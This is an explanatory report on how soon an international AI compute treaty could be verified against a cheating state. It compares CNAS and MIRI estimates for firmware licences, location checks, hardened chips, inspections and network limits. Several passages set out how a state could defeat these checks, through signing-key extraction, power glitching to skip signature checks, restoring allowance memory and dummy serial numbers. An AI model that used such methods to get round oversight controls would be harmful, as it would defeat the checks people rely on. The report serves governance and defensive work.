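# How many years until an AI compute treaty can be verified against a cheating state

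## What must be verified, against whom, and what counts as ready

An AI compute treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train or run the most capable AI models. "Compute" means both the specialised chips that do this work and the amount of calculation they perform. So far, such treaties have only been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. These four would ban training outright above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure training. The most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with about 10²⁵, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

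A government that keeps to such a limit while a rival secretly breaks it could fall behind, so states will probably want a way to check. Verification means checking that another party follows the agreed rules, normally by detecting violations. Wasil and colleagues want violations to be detected reliably and before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage. Expert estimates for building verification technology into hardware range from two years to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

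### Why a treaty would watch the chips

Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability, takes algorithms, data, electricity and a great many chips. Algorithms and data are poorly suited to counting because anyone can copy them and send them around the world. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, prefer hardware as the point of control because it is physical and a government can withhold it. Electricity is easy to measure but is used throughout the economy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, think accounting for chips would intrude less on the rest of the economy.

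High-end AI chips for data centres are also a tiny share of all chips produced, less than 0.00025% as of 2023 by an estimate O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly every phone, car and laptop unaffected. Few firms can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the factories need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory onward, and that states could halt production if tracking failed.

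Chips become less useful for verification over time, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer of them and newer training methods let developers spread them over many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that chipmaking may not stay as concentrated as it is now, so a verification system that takes many years to build could be less effective by the time it is ready. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will last forever. They propose a narrower use for verification, which is to monitor the newest and most capable systems while the rest of the world prepares its defences.

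### Declared and undeclared computing

In the system Baker and colleagues describe, anyone who owns or uses thousands of high-end AI chips would confidentially declare what they own and what they ran. The inspector would then have to check that the declared computing was what its owner said it was, that it broke no rule, and that nobody did large-scale computing without declaring it.

A state might declare a data centre of 20,000 chips and report that they spent six months answering chatbot queries. The report would be false if the chips had been training a banned model instead. An inspector could test for this by re-running random pieces of the declared work on a mutually trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides accept as secure, and comparing the results. The report could also be accurate but incomplete, if the chips answered the queries in half the time and trained the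 banned model in the other half. To catch that, the inspector needs an independent measure of how much computing the chips did in total.

Power readings seem to help mainly when the inspector can also re-run the declared work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible when the owner is trying to fool the inspector. In the worst case, the reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which makes it close to useless as a limit. A schedule they designed to match the declared job's energy use hid at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% only under the tightest restrictions they considered, such as letting the inspector re-run the declared work at the operating point the machines actually used.

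Finding chips at undeclared sites is closer to intelligence work. Koopmanschap and Barten begin with data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder probably has identifiable owners too, but perhaps a million chips do not, so they use that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Satellites can help find large sites. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip, and the field's usual yardstick) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in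 its sample and missed every smaller one.

All of this assumes that the owner is not hiding compute. If a state is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect more than published work suggests.

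Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part, because a cheater needs only one gap and will pick the widest. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals concentrate on chips already under supervision, and research since then has the same slant. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a known cluster, but puts undeclared chips outside its scope. A forecast of when such equipment will work therefore covers only half the task, unless someone has also kept track of the chips.

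### The state as attacker

Most of these analyses assume a formidable cheater. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask the reader to imagine the United States and China checking each other. The cheater is then one of the most capable states in the world, has the chips in its own buildings, and may spend billions of dollars on evasion alone. They want verification to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long.

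Chip designers built today's security for cloud companies that rent out machines to customers who never touch them. A state, by contrast, can open the chip's package, rewire circuits with a focused beam of ions and probe the wiring for secrets. Ansari is somewhat reassured because this work is slow and must be done one chip at a time, so even a rich state could hardly repeat it on thousands. A backdoor is worse because a state that inserts one during design, fabrication or packaging compromises a whole production run. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found no single countermeasure that gives enough protection. An accidental design flaw can also affect a whole production run. Engineers typically cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

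How much protection is enough depends on what the cheater fears. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. For a treaty, the covert and open cases matter most. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it. If it were exposed, the other parties might abandon their own restraint, impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or, at the extreme, attack the data centre. A good chance of detection can therefore deter it, provided that detection comes before the cheating has achieved its aim.

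An overt adversary has decided that violating the treaty is worth the punishment. It expels the inspectors and runs the chips anyway, so even perfect detection would add nothing to what the other parties can already see. To stop it, they need outside force or chips that will not work without permission, for example because they depend on a licence key that the other parties must periodically renew. This kind of prevention is harder to build than a detection system, and harder to agree on because rivals could use the licence to disable a state's chips. Scher and Thiergart mostly confine themselves to covert cheating. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate problem, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states.

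### Keys, attestation and tampering

Most schemes for checking a chip from the inside depend on a signing key, a secret number stored in the chip that it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but only a holder of the secret key can produce the signature. Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture.

With secure boot, a chip checks at start-up that its maker, or perhaps an inspector under a treaty, has signed its firmware, the low-level code that governs its behaviour. The chip will not start with any other firmware. Related mechanisms keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone. With attestation, the chip issues a signed statement about its identity, configuration or activity, which someone far away can check. CNAS notes that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

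A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor that hides its data from the machine's owner and can attest to the code it runs. It lets two parties who distrust each other run a test together. One supplies a secret model and the other supplies secret questions. Both read the test program beforehand, and only the result comes out. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration along these lines by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Harack considers the commercial version, known as confidential computing, probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, but he thinks it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

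All of this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, as a location check shows. A server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. But if a state extracts the key and loads it into another machine at the declared site, that machine can answer in the chip's place while the real chip trains a banned model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore regard key extraction as the main security issue in location checks. A cheater could also use the stolen key to sign false statements about software or workload, and every signature would pass.

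Engineers can protect the key to two different standards. Tamper-evident hardware may let an attacker in, but the break-in leaves marks that an inspector can find. Tamper-proof hardware resists the attack and, on detecting one, erases its secrets or disables the chip. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and sees full tamper-proofing as a way to reduce the number of visits needed. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties in general, by analogy with nuclear inspections. That seems right against a covert adversary, which fears detection. But tamper evidence doesn't slow down an overt adversary, which has already locked out the inspectors who would look for the marks. An estimate for tamper-evident chips is therefore little help in predicting when tamper-proof ones will exist.

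### When the clock starts and stops

"Five years until verification is ready" has no meaning until someone says five years from when, and ready for what.

"Five years" most naturally means five years from today. Engineers more often count from the day chipmakers begin work; the CNAS estimate, for example, is an amount of "technical effort" by leading firms. A forecaster could also count from the first serious funding, or from a political decision to go ahead. Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that of the United States after 9/11, but worldwide. Nobody knows when such a decision might come, and an estimate that starts there leaves out the wait for it.

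The date also depends on what counts as ready. A laboratory prototype shows that an idea works when nobody is attacking it, and some of the most important parts don't have one yet. Ansari places on-chip counting of operations at 2 to 3 on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (proven operation). That rating means it is plausible but has no working prototype. First installation in a real data centre comes after the prototype, and coverage of most frontier computing comes later still, because older chips that lack the new features keep working for years. A treaty against a cheating state also needs equipment that has survived attack by a state's own experts.

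Suppose engineers need two years to build a hardened AI chip, and tell a minister that it is two years away, counting from the day they start. A treaty negotiator needs to know when the other side's computing can be checked, which in this example is eight years away. Governments take two years to agree and fund the work, the engineers take two years to build the chip, and it takes another four years, a figure Ansari takes from CNAS, before enough of the new chips are in use.

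Those eight years still include no time for attack by experts, which is the hardest stage to estimate because a team can never finish looking for flaws. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module, a component dedicated to guarding secrets such as keys, that they had been able to examine. Academics in the same interviews said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, so there is little evidence of how long a government's specialists would need before they trusted one. CNAS suggested in 2024 that the US government begin with a public prize for finding security flaws in existing AI chips.

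## The CNAS estimate of January 2024: firmware in months, hardened chips in 18 months to four years

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardened chips, a range that several later forecasts start from. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Their most immediate concern was smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and they wanted the chips to help enforce those restrictions. They saw treaties as a later use for the same mechanisms. Treaties are harder to verify this way because a cheating state could use its laboratories to tamper with the chips, a resource smugglers rarely have.

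### Three settings, three stages

Aarne and his co-authors think that most of the necessary functions already exist in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Many multiplayer video games, for instance, rely on a small security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The missing part is resistance to an attacker who has physical possession of the chip.

The tamper resistance a chip needs depends on which of the three CNAS settings it will face. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, matches each setting to a protection, though it calls the match rough. In a minimally adversarial setting, where the owner makes little effort to defeat the mechanism, a firmware update may be enough. A covert adversary calls for tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections. Against an open adversary, who won't let inspectors in, the chip has to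 be tamper-proof.

CNAS proposed building these in the same order. Chipmakers would first send firmware updates to chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion, as an extra precaution on sales that would happen anyway. Tamper-evident devices would come next, and later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing. The government would grant export licences based on each device's security features, relying on the mechanisms in less demanding settings first. Chipmakers could also build the features in early and leave them switched off until somebody needed them.

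The estimate of months for firmware is a best case, and firmware is the weakest stage. CNAS expected its mechanisms to take months to develop and deploy if everything went well, and years in the most likely case. The newsletter also estimates months for the firmware versions, but adds that they lack strong security guarantees.

### How a firmware licence works

A chip with an operating licence runs for a limited time and then needs a new key, like subscription software. In the full CNAS design, a hardened security module on the chip checks that the firmware is current and the licence valid, and blocks the chip if either check fails. A firmware-based version would do the same with parts already in today's chips.

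The licence issuer, either the manufacturer or a regulator, keeps a secret signing key, and the chip stores only the matching public key. When a licence is about to run out, the chip generates a fresh random number, which its owner sends to the issuer along with the chip's identity. The issuer checks its records for the chip. If someone has reported it stolen, or its owner has refused a required check, the issuer does not renew the licence and the chip eventually stops. Otherwise the issuer signs a message containing the chip's identity, the random number and a new allowance. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it just generated, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. Then it resumes work.

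The owner can carry these messages by hand, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. Engineers call this offline licensing. Petrie published a firmware design for it in May 2024, four months after the CNAS report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites the paper.

An allowance can be a period of time or an amount of computation. Computation is probably the safer choice for a disconnected chip, which has no outside clock. Under a treaty, the size of the allowance would determine how long a state could keep computing after openly breaking the agreement. If each licence covered 30 days of work at full speed, a state that expelled the inspectors would have at most 30 days of such work left. Shorter licences would reduce that time but give the issuer more power over the other side's economy.

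Firmware can ship quickly because it doesn't require redesigning chips, booking factory time or waiting for old machines to wear out. Secure boot already stops owners from loading a modified version without the licence check. The H100 also has counters that track its arithmetic, memory accesses and power use, and Ansari notes that engineers could adapt them to enforce a licensed maximum. But the counters were built for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware interfaces can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest approach against an adversary.

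An exporter can install the update before shipping the chips. A state that already has 20,000 chips in its data centres has to agree to install it, and the other side then needs a trustworthy way to confirm that it did. The chip must also block a return to its previous firmware, which still carries a valid signature from the manufacturer but contains no licence check.

A state could install the update and then attack it. Its engineers might disturb the chip's power supply at the instant the processor compares signatures, so that it skips the comparison. They might also copy the memory that records the remaining allowance and restore the copy whenever the allowance runs low. A programming error would be more useful to them, because a firmware flaw can work on every chip that runs the same code, while a physical attack has to be repeated on each chip. CNAS proposes forcing owners to install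 security patches by preventing outdated chips from running. That works only while the chip still enforces the licence, and a flaw in the licence check itself would let the owner ignore the patch too.

### How a location check works

A location check is less ambitious, since it only reports where the chip is and leaves it running. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several methods and found those based on signal delay the most promising. Satellite positioning is a poor fit because GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

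Delay-based checks use "landmark" servers at known locations. Say a chip should be in Malaysia and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. The server times the chip's signed reply to a challenge. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond on the timer allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

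A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A reply from a chip in Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds on any network.

Slow cables, busy routers and the time a chip takes to sign its reply can make the chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer. A reply after 40 milliseconds means the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away. It could be in Beijing, or in Malaysia on a bad connection, so someone has to go and check. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen therefore recommend pairing pings with physical inspections in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found pings more robust than inventory software or video inspections, and cheaper than physical inspections as the number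 of chips grows. They also think the method has significant shortcomings that have had too little attention.

The most serious problem for a treaty is the theft of the chip's signing key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a key. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is encouraging, but re-identifying an undisguised chip is easier than identifying one that a state has worked hard to disguise.

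CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. China would hardly accept that for its own data centres, so a treaty would need servers that both sides trust, close enough to the chips for response times to locate them. Even then, a successful check would show only where a chip is, and a chip at its declared location could still be training a banned model.

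### What had shipped by December 2026

Nvidia had a working version of location-verification software about 23 months after the CNAS report. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately but not yet released it. Customers could choose to install it, and it used the chips' confidential-computing features to indicate which country the chips were in. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, Nvidia planned to offer it first on its newer Blackwell chips and presented it mainly as a way for customers to monitor the health and inventory of their machines, and explicitly not as a "kill switch".

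The product, Fleet Intelligence, was voluntary for almost a year. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that it will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the system relies on communication delays and data reported by the servers, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. Those chips are about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The server data would be of little use against a state, because the state controls the servers.

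Congress has moved more slowly. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says these could include periodic check-ins with a server, export certificates or software that authenticates the chip. None of these necessarily requires hardened hardware. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

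Nvidia's representatives apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised the interview, noted that Nvidia's representatives had put nothing in writing and that the company had not confirmed Foster's account. On 12 November 2026 the bill was still one of three chip-security proposals that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

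The Commerce Department has issued rules on remote access to AI servers, which affect Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia said it would apply the rules worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, gives 19 November as the date they took effect. Nvidia has set its tracking requirement as a condition for some of its customers, and a rival government does not have a customer's reason to comply.

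The CNAS estimate of "months" was probably right for the engineering. Nobody outside Nvidia knows when its team began, but the company built the software to run on existing chips. Getting anyone to use it took much longer. Nvidia first made location checks compulsory for a class of customers almost three years after the CNAS report.

The forecast for the licence itself has had no comparable test, because what Nvidia released can report on a chip but cannot switch it off. Political support for switching chips off has also weakened. Even supporters of the Chip Security Act reject kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defending the bill, says the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning. Either way, a law of this kind would not bring operating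 licences closer.

China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors after American politicians began to call for location verification, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia strongly denies that they do. But under a treaty, China would need to be able to check for itself, and a firmware update written and signed by an American company is a poor basis for that.

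Apparently nobody has published a test of either mechanism against a state's own specialists. Fleet Intelligence has run on many chips, but their operators are commercial customers who want Nvidia to keep supplying them, which is close to the minimally adversarial setting. This is useful evidence that the software works at scale, but very weak evidence that it would work against a government willing to open the chips.

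### Eighteen months to four years, or four to eight?

The better-known CNAS figure is for hardened chips. Aarne and his co-authors thought chipmakers could add the missing functions with moderate effort by extending existing features. They saw hardware security as the main difficulty, "particularly for tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing", and estimated that leading firms could achieve it with between 18 months and four years of technical effort. Their summary gives one range for both levels of protection and doesn't break it down by task.

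*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* uses a table in the same report to give a longer estimate of four to eight years for developing full tamper-proofing. It estimates one to four years for tamper-evident hardware, also based on the CNAS forecast.

| Setting | Protection | CNAS summary | Newsletter's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Firmware update | Short term | Months |
| Covertly adversarial | Tamper-evident chips with inspections | 18 months to 4 years | 1 to 4 years |
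| Openly adversarial | Tamper-proof chips | 18 months to 4 years | 4 to 8 years |

The two versions are easiest to reconcile if the shorter range covers a first generation of hardened chips, good enough where inspectors can visit, and the longer one covers chips that must resist tampering by a state without any inspections. That would fit the staged plan, in which tamper-proofing comes last, but not quite the summary, which lists tamper-proofing alongside tamper evidence. For a treaty, it is safer to use 18 months to four years only for tamper-evident chips, and the newsletter's figure of four to eight years for anything stronger.

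Adding the four years that Ansari allows for deployment turns the shorter range into five and a half to eight years. This is close to the newsletter's four to eight years, but that range covers development alone. With time added for replacing chips in major data centres, the newsletter's total is six to twelve years from early 2026.

All of these estimates depend on chip companies doing the work. CNAS expected them to carry out the large majority of the research and development, because the mechanisms have to go into commercial chips. Outside laboratories could help with some parts, such as tamper-proof enclosures. To encourage the companies to do this, Aarne and his co-authors proposed an executive order, a working group led by the US standards agency NIST, and a promise of continued or easier access to certain foreign markets for firms that built specified security features. Since export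 restrictions cost chipmakers a lot of revenue, CNAS thought such promises could get the research funded without public money.

According to the newsletter's author, chip companies have not led the work on tamper evidence and tamper-proofing so far, and small firms have taken up some of it. Tamper Sec is developing physical defences that owners can add to existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that would destroy itself if tampered with. Little public information exists on how secure either product is compared with what CNAS had in mind. The author still shortens the tamper-proofing estimate by about a year to account for progress since 2024, though with great uncertainty. That reduction may be too large, because a chipmaker that wanted the protection inside its own design might have to start from the beginning.

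The forecast is hard to score because CNAS estimated how long a project would take, and there is little sign that the leading firms have begun it on the scale the estimate assumes. Counting from January 2024, the hardened chips would be ready between July 2025 and January 2028. If the firms started in January 2027, the range would be July 2028 to January 2031.

### From one lock to ten thousand

An attacker who defeats a single firmware licence check can unlock the whole chip. In 2025 Petrie proposed a hardware successor that would spread the checking across thousands of small circuits. Ansari, who reviewed the design, describes security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, scattered across the chip. Each block checks the licence independently and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80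 billion on an H100.

Each block works much like a small version of the firmware licence. It generates its own random number from electrical noise, verifies the issuer's signature and keeps an allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. When the allowance reaches zero, the part of the chip it controls stops. The issuer's public key is stored in memory whose contents the factory fixes in the chip's physical layout, so no software can replace it.

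Unlike a chip that has to prove its location, a licence block holds no secret that a state could steal, only a public key, which can't be used to forge licences. The attacker has to change the circuit in each block instead. For 20,000 chips, that would mean changing up to 200 million blocks, although a state might settle for freeing part of each chip.

Having many blocks helps less against an attack that reaches all of them at once. They share a power supply and a design, so a well-chosen electrical disturbance or a single logical error might defeat every one. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could license every chip in the world. Ansari also notes that the blocks are physically exposed, spread across the surface of the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. The blocks could stop a state that had expelled the inspectors, but because they measure only how much a chip computes,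 they could not distinguish a banned training run from chatbot queries within the same allowance.

Engineers could make the blocks from standard circuit components in existing factories, which should shorten the work. But they would have to build the blocks into a new chip, because no update can add them to the millions of chips already in use. For on-chip metering of this kind, Ansari uses the CNAS range of 18 months to four years. Nvidia releases a new data-centre chip design every one to two years, according to the newsletter author, so a team that misses the deadline for one generation has to wait for the next.

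## The MIRI estimates of November 2024: a range of years for each mechanism

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave a separate range of years for each of about a hundred ways to verify an AI agreement. Ten months earlier, CNAS had given a single range for hardened chips. Scher and Thiergart's list runs from interviews with researchers, which need no new technology, to AI systems with mathematically proven safety, which nobody can build yet.

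MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work repeats the institute's view that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. MIRI wants states to agree to a halt, so it has a reason to hope that verification is feasible, but Scher and Thiergart are frank about how weak their numbers are.

### What the years include

MIRI reviewed existing research, talked to experts and estimated how long it would take to "design and implement" each mechanism. Its estimates cover more than the CNAS figure, which was for technical effort alone. If a mechanism needs new AI chips, the estimate includes the time to make enough of them to matter, which MIRI expects to take more than a year.

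The MIRI estimates assume worldwide political will similar to that in the United States after 9/11. This removes the years that governments might spend negotiating and finding money, and leaves mostly research and development. The estimates also assume that governments could easily find the thousands of people needed to build and install many of the mechanisms. MIRI calls these "very optimistic assumptions" and has low confidence in most of the figures, which it describes as quick and preliminary.

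MIRI also rates each mechanism's feasibility. High means that MIRI knows of no major technological hurdle and that "the world basically knows how to do this", apart from some fiddly details. Medium means that the mechanism still requires an invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably produce in a year. Low means that the mechanism is a very difficult engineering project or that governments would be particularly unlikely to accept it.

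These are the entries that matter most for a compute treaty, followed by the three longest in the appendix:

| Mechanism | Rating | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | under 1 |
| Speed limits on data-centre networks | High | 1–2 |
| Operating licences in firmware | Medium | 1–3 |
| Trusted execution environments | Medium | 1–4 |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 |
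| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | 2–4 |
| FlexHEG (a secure processor and enclosure added to an AI chip) | Medium | 2–5 |
| Mutually trusted cluster | Medium | 1–6 |
| Software that blocks training operations | Low | 2–15 |
| Provably safe AI | Medium | 3–15 |
| AI systems trained not to help break treaties | Medium | 1–100? |

A mechanism with a High rating may still take years to be ready. Engineers know how to time a chip's replies, for example, but Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years for location checks because a state might be able to extract the signing key from today's chips.

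Much of the spread in the ranges seems to come from uncertainty about whether a state could break the security of existing chips. The H100 already has a trusted execution environment that works on a single chip, and extending it to several may not be too difficult, but nobody has tested it hard enough to know whether it would withstand a state's attack. If it would, a year might be enough; otherwise, chipmakers would need to design a new chip, which could take up to four years. The same doubt affects the estimates for chip identity, signing messages and preventing a return to old firmware. A well-funded attempt to break existing chips could therefore narrow several ranges at once, and governments could pay for one without waiting for a treaty.

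Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for firmware licences, much longer than the months that CNAS gave as a best case. Even then, they think the licences would be very unlikely to hold up against a state. They suggest adding security cameras or other tamper-evident measures, which require access to the building.

Tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips have the same range, one to five years, although tamper-proofing has the lower rating. The CNAS summary also gave both levels of protection a single range, so the MIRI estimates fit it better than they fit the newsletter's reading of four to eight years for full tamper-proofing. This support is weak, though. Scher and Thiergart list the CNAS report as previous work for both entries, so their estimates are not independent of it, and the range is wide enough that one kind of chip could take much longer than the other.

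The mutually trusted cluster has the longest range of years of any equipment a treaty is likely to need. Each side would have to believe that no company involved in making the cluster's chips, such as Nvidia, TSMC or Micron, had planted a weakness in them, which could take years of joint work. A cruder version might be ready sooner if staff lived on site with little outside contact and operators restricted how much data could leave.

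The three longest entries matter less for a compute treaty. One would block backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust a model during training. It resembles permitted calculations so closely that blocking it may be impossible. Another would train AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think a large research effort could make current systems resist manipulation within a few years, but they can't put an upper limit on the time needed for much more advanced ones. An entry of "1–100?" years seems unlikely to pass the test of 200 experts for one year, so the ratings are probably as rough as the ranges.

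### Inspectors in place of secure chips

Scher and Thiergart write that if a national government made verification a priority, minimal versions of many mechanisms could be ready in months and more robust ones in a few years. They also write that the vast majority of the approaches need years of research and development first. These statements are compatible because inspectors can do in person much of what secure chips would do remotely, such as confirming a chip's location without a signed message.

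Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 60 chips at random from the register and go to look for them, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the state has moved only 100, that chance falls to about one in four, and the inspectors need to look for roughly 600 chips to get back to 95%.

Inspectors could check the chips in a building against a list of serial numbers, and Scher and Thiergart think states could set this up in under a year. But a state could cheat by putting copied serial numbers on dummy chips, or by moving the real chips after the inspectors leave. The inspectors would therefore also need cameras inside the building and joint control of its exits, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take less than two years. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar arrangements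 under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving certain former missile factories.

MIRI estimated in November 2024 that secure remote location checks were at least two years away. If the checks needed new chips, engineers would have to design and test them, and each side would have to satisfy itself that they had no backdoor. But a state would not have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and might reveal only the general area where its chips were. In 2026, MIRI still said that inspections could begin almost immediately, while remote checks needed better protection against tampering.

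Once inspectors have located the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. They could read the code, but it might be among a government's most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see it could live on site, with restricted contact with their home country, until the secrets are out of date, which might take months or a couple of years.

### Slowing the network instead of reading the code

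Scher and Thiergart describe one method in more detail, which needs access to the building but not to the code. Large-scale training uses thousands of chips that exchange huge amounts of data. Inference, or running a finished model, needs far fewer chips, and a chatbot's inputs and outputs are mostly text. Inspectors could therefore require the owner to divide the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Cameras and visits would show whether anyone had changed the cables.

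Their example uses Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They limit the connection between groups to one megabit per second, compared with the 400 gigabits a data centre might normally use. In a common form of training, each group works on different data and then shares its corrections to the model. One full set of corrections is about as large as the model and would take 75 days to send, whereas Meta's training run completed a step about every 6.2 seconds.

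Developers have found ways to exchange corrections less often and to compress them. Scher and Thiergart think combining such methods could reduce the traffic 10,000-fold. Each step would then take about 11 minutes on average, still roughly 100 times slower than in Meta's run, which is about the slowdown Scher and Thiergart were aiming for.

Loading an approved model under the same limit would take 75 days, so they propose a switch that briefly allows fast connections, perhaps once every 48 hours. A hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for training, so each group might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Services that generate images or video might have to stop, or run under closer supervision. A change in how developers train models would be harder to deal with, because if most of the work became generating artificial training data, which is itself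 inference, limiting connection speeds might do little to slow it.

Scher and Thiergart expected the network limits to take one to two years. Like the other methods that rely on inspectors, the limits are suited to use against a state that cheats in secret, because a state willing to leave the treaty openly can reconnect the fast cables.

### A treaty that starts with what exists

A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would rely on inspectors at first and add secure hardware if it becomes available. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

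Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It must also submit a register of these clusters and update it every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. Chips from smaller sites may have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely.

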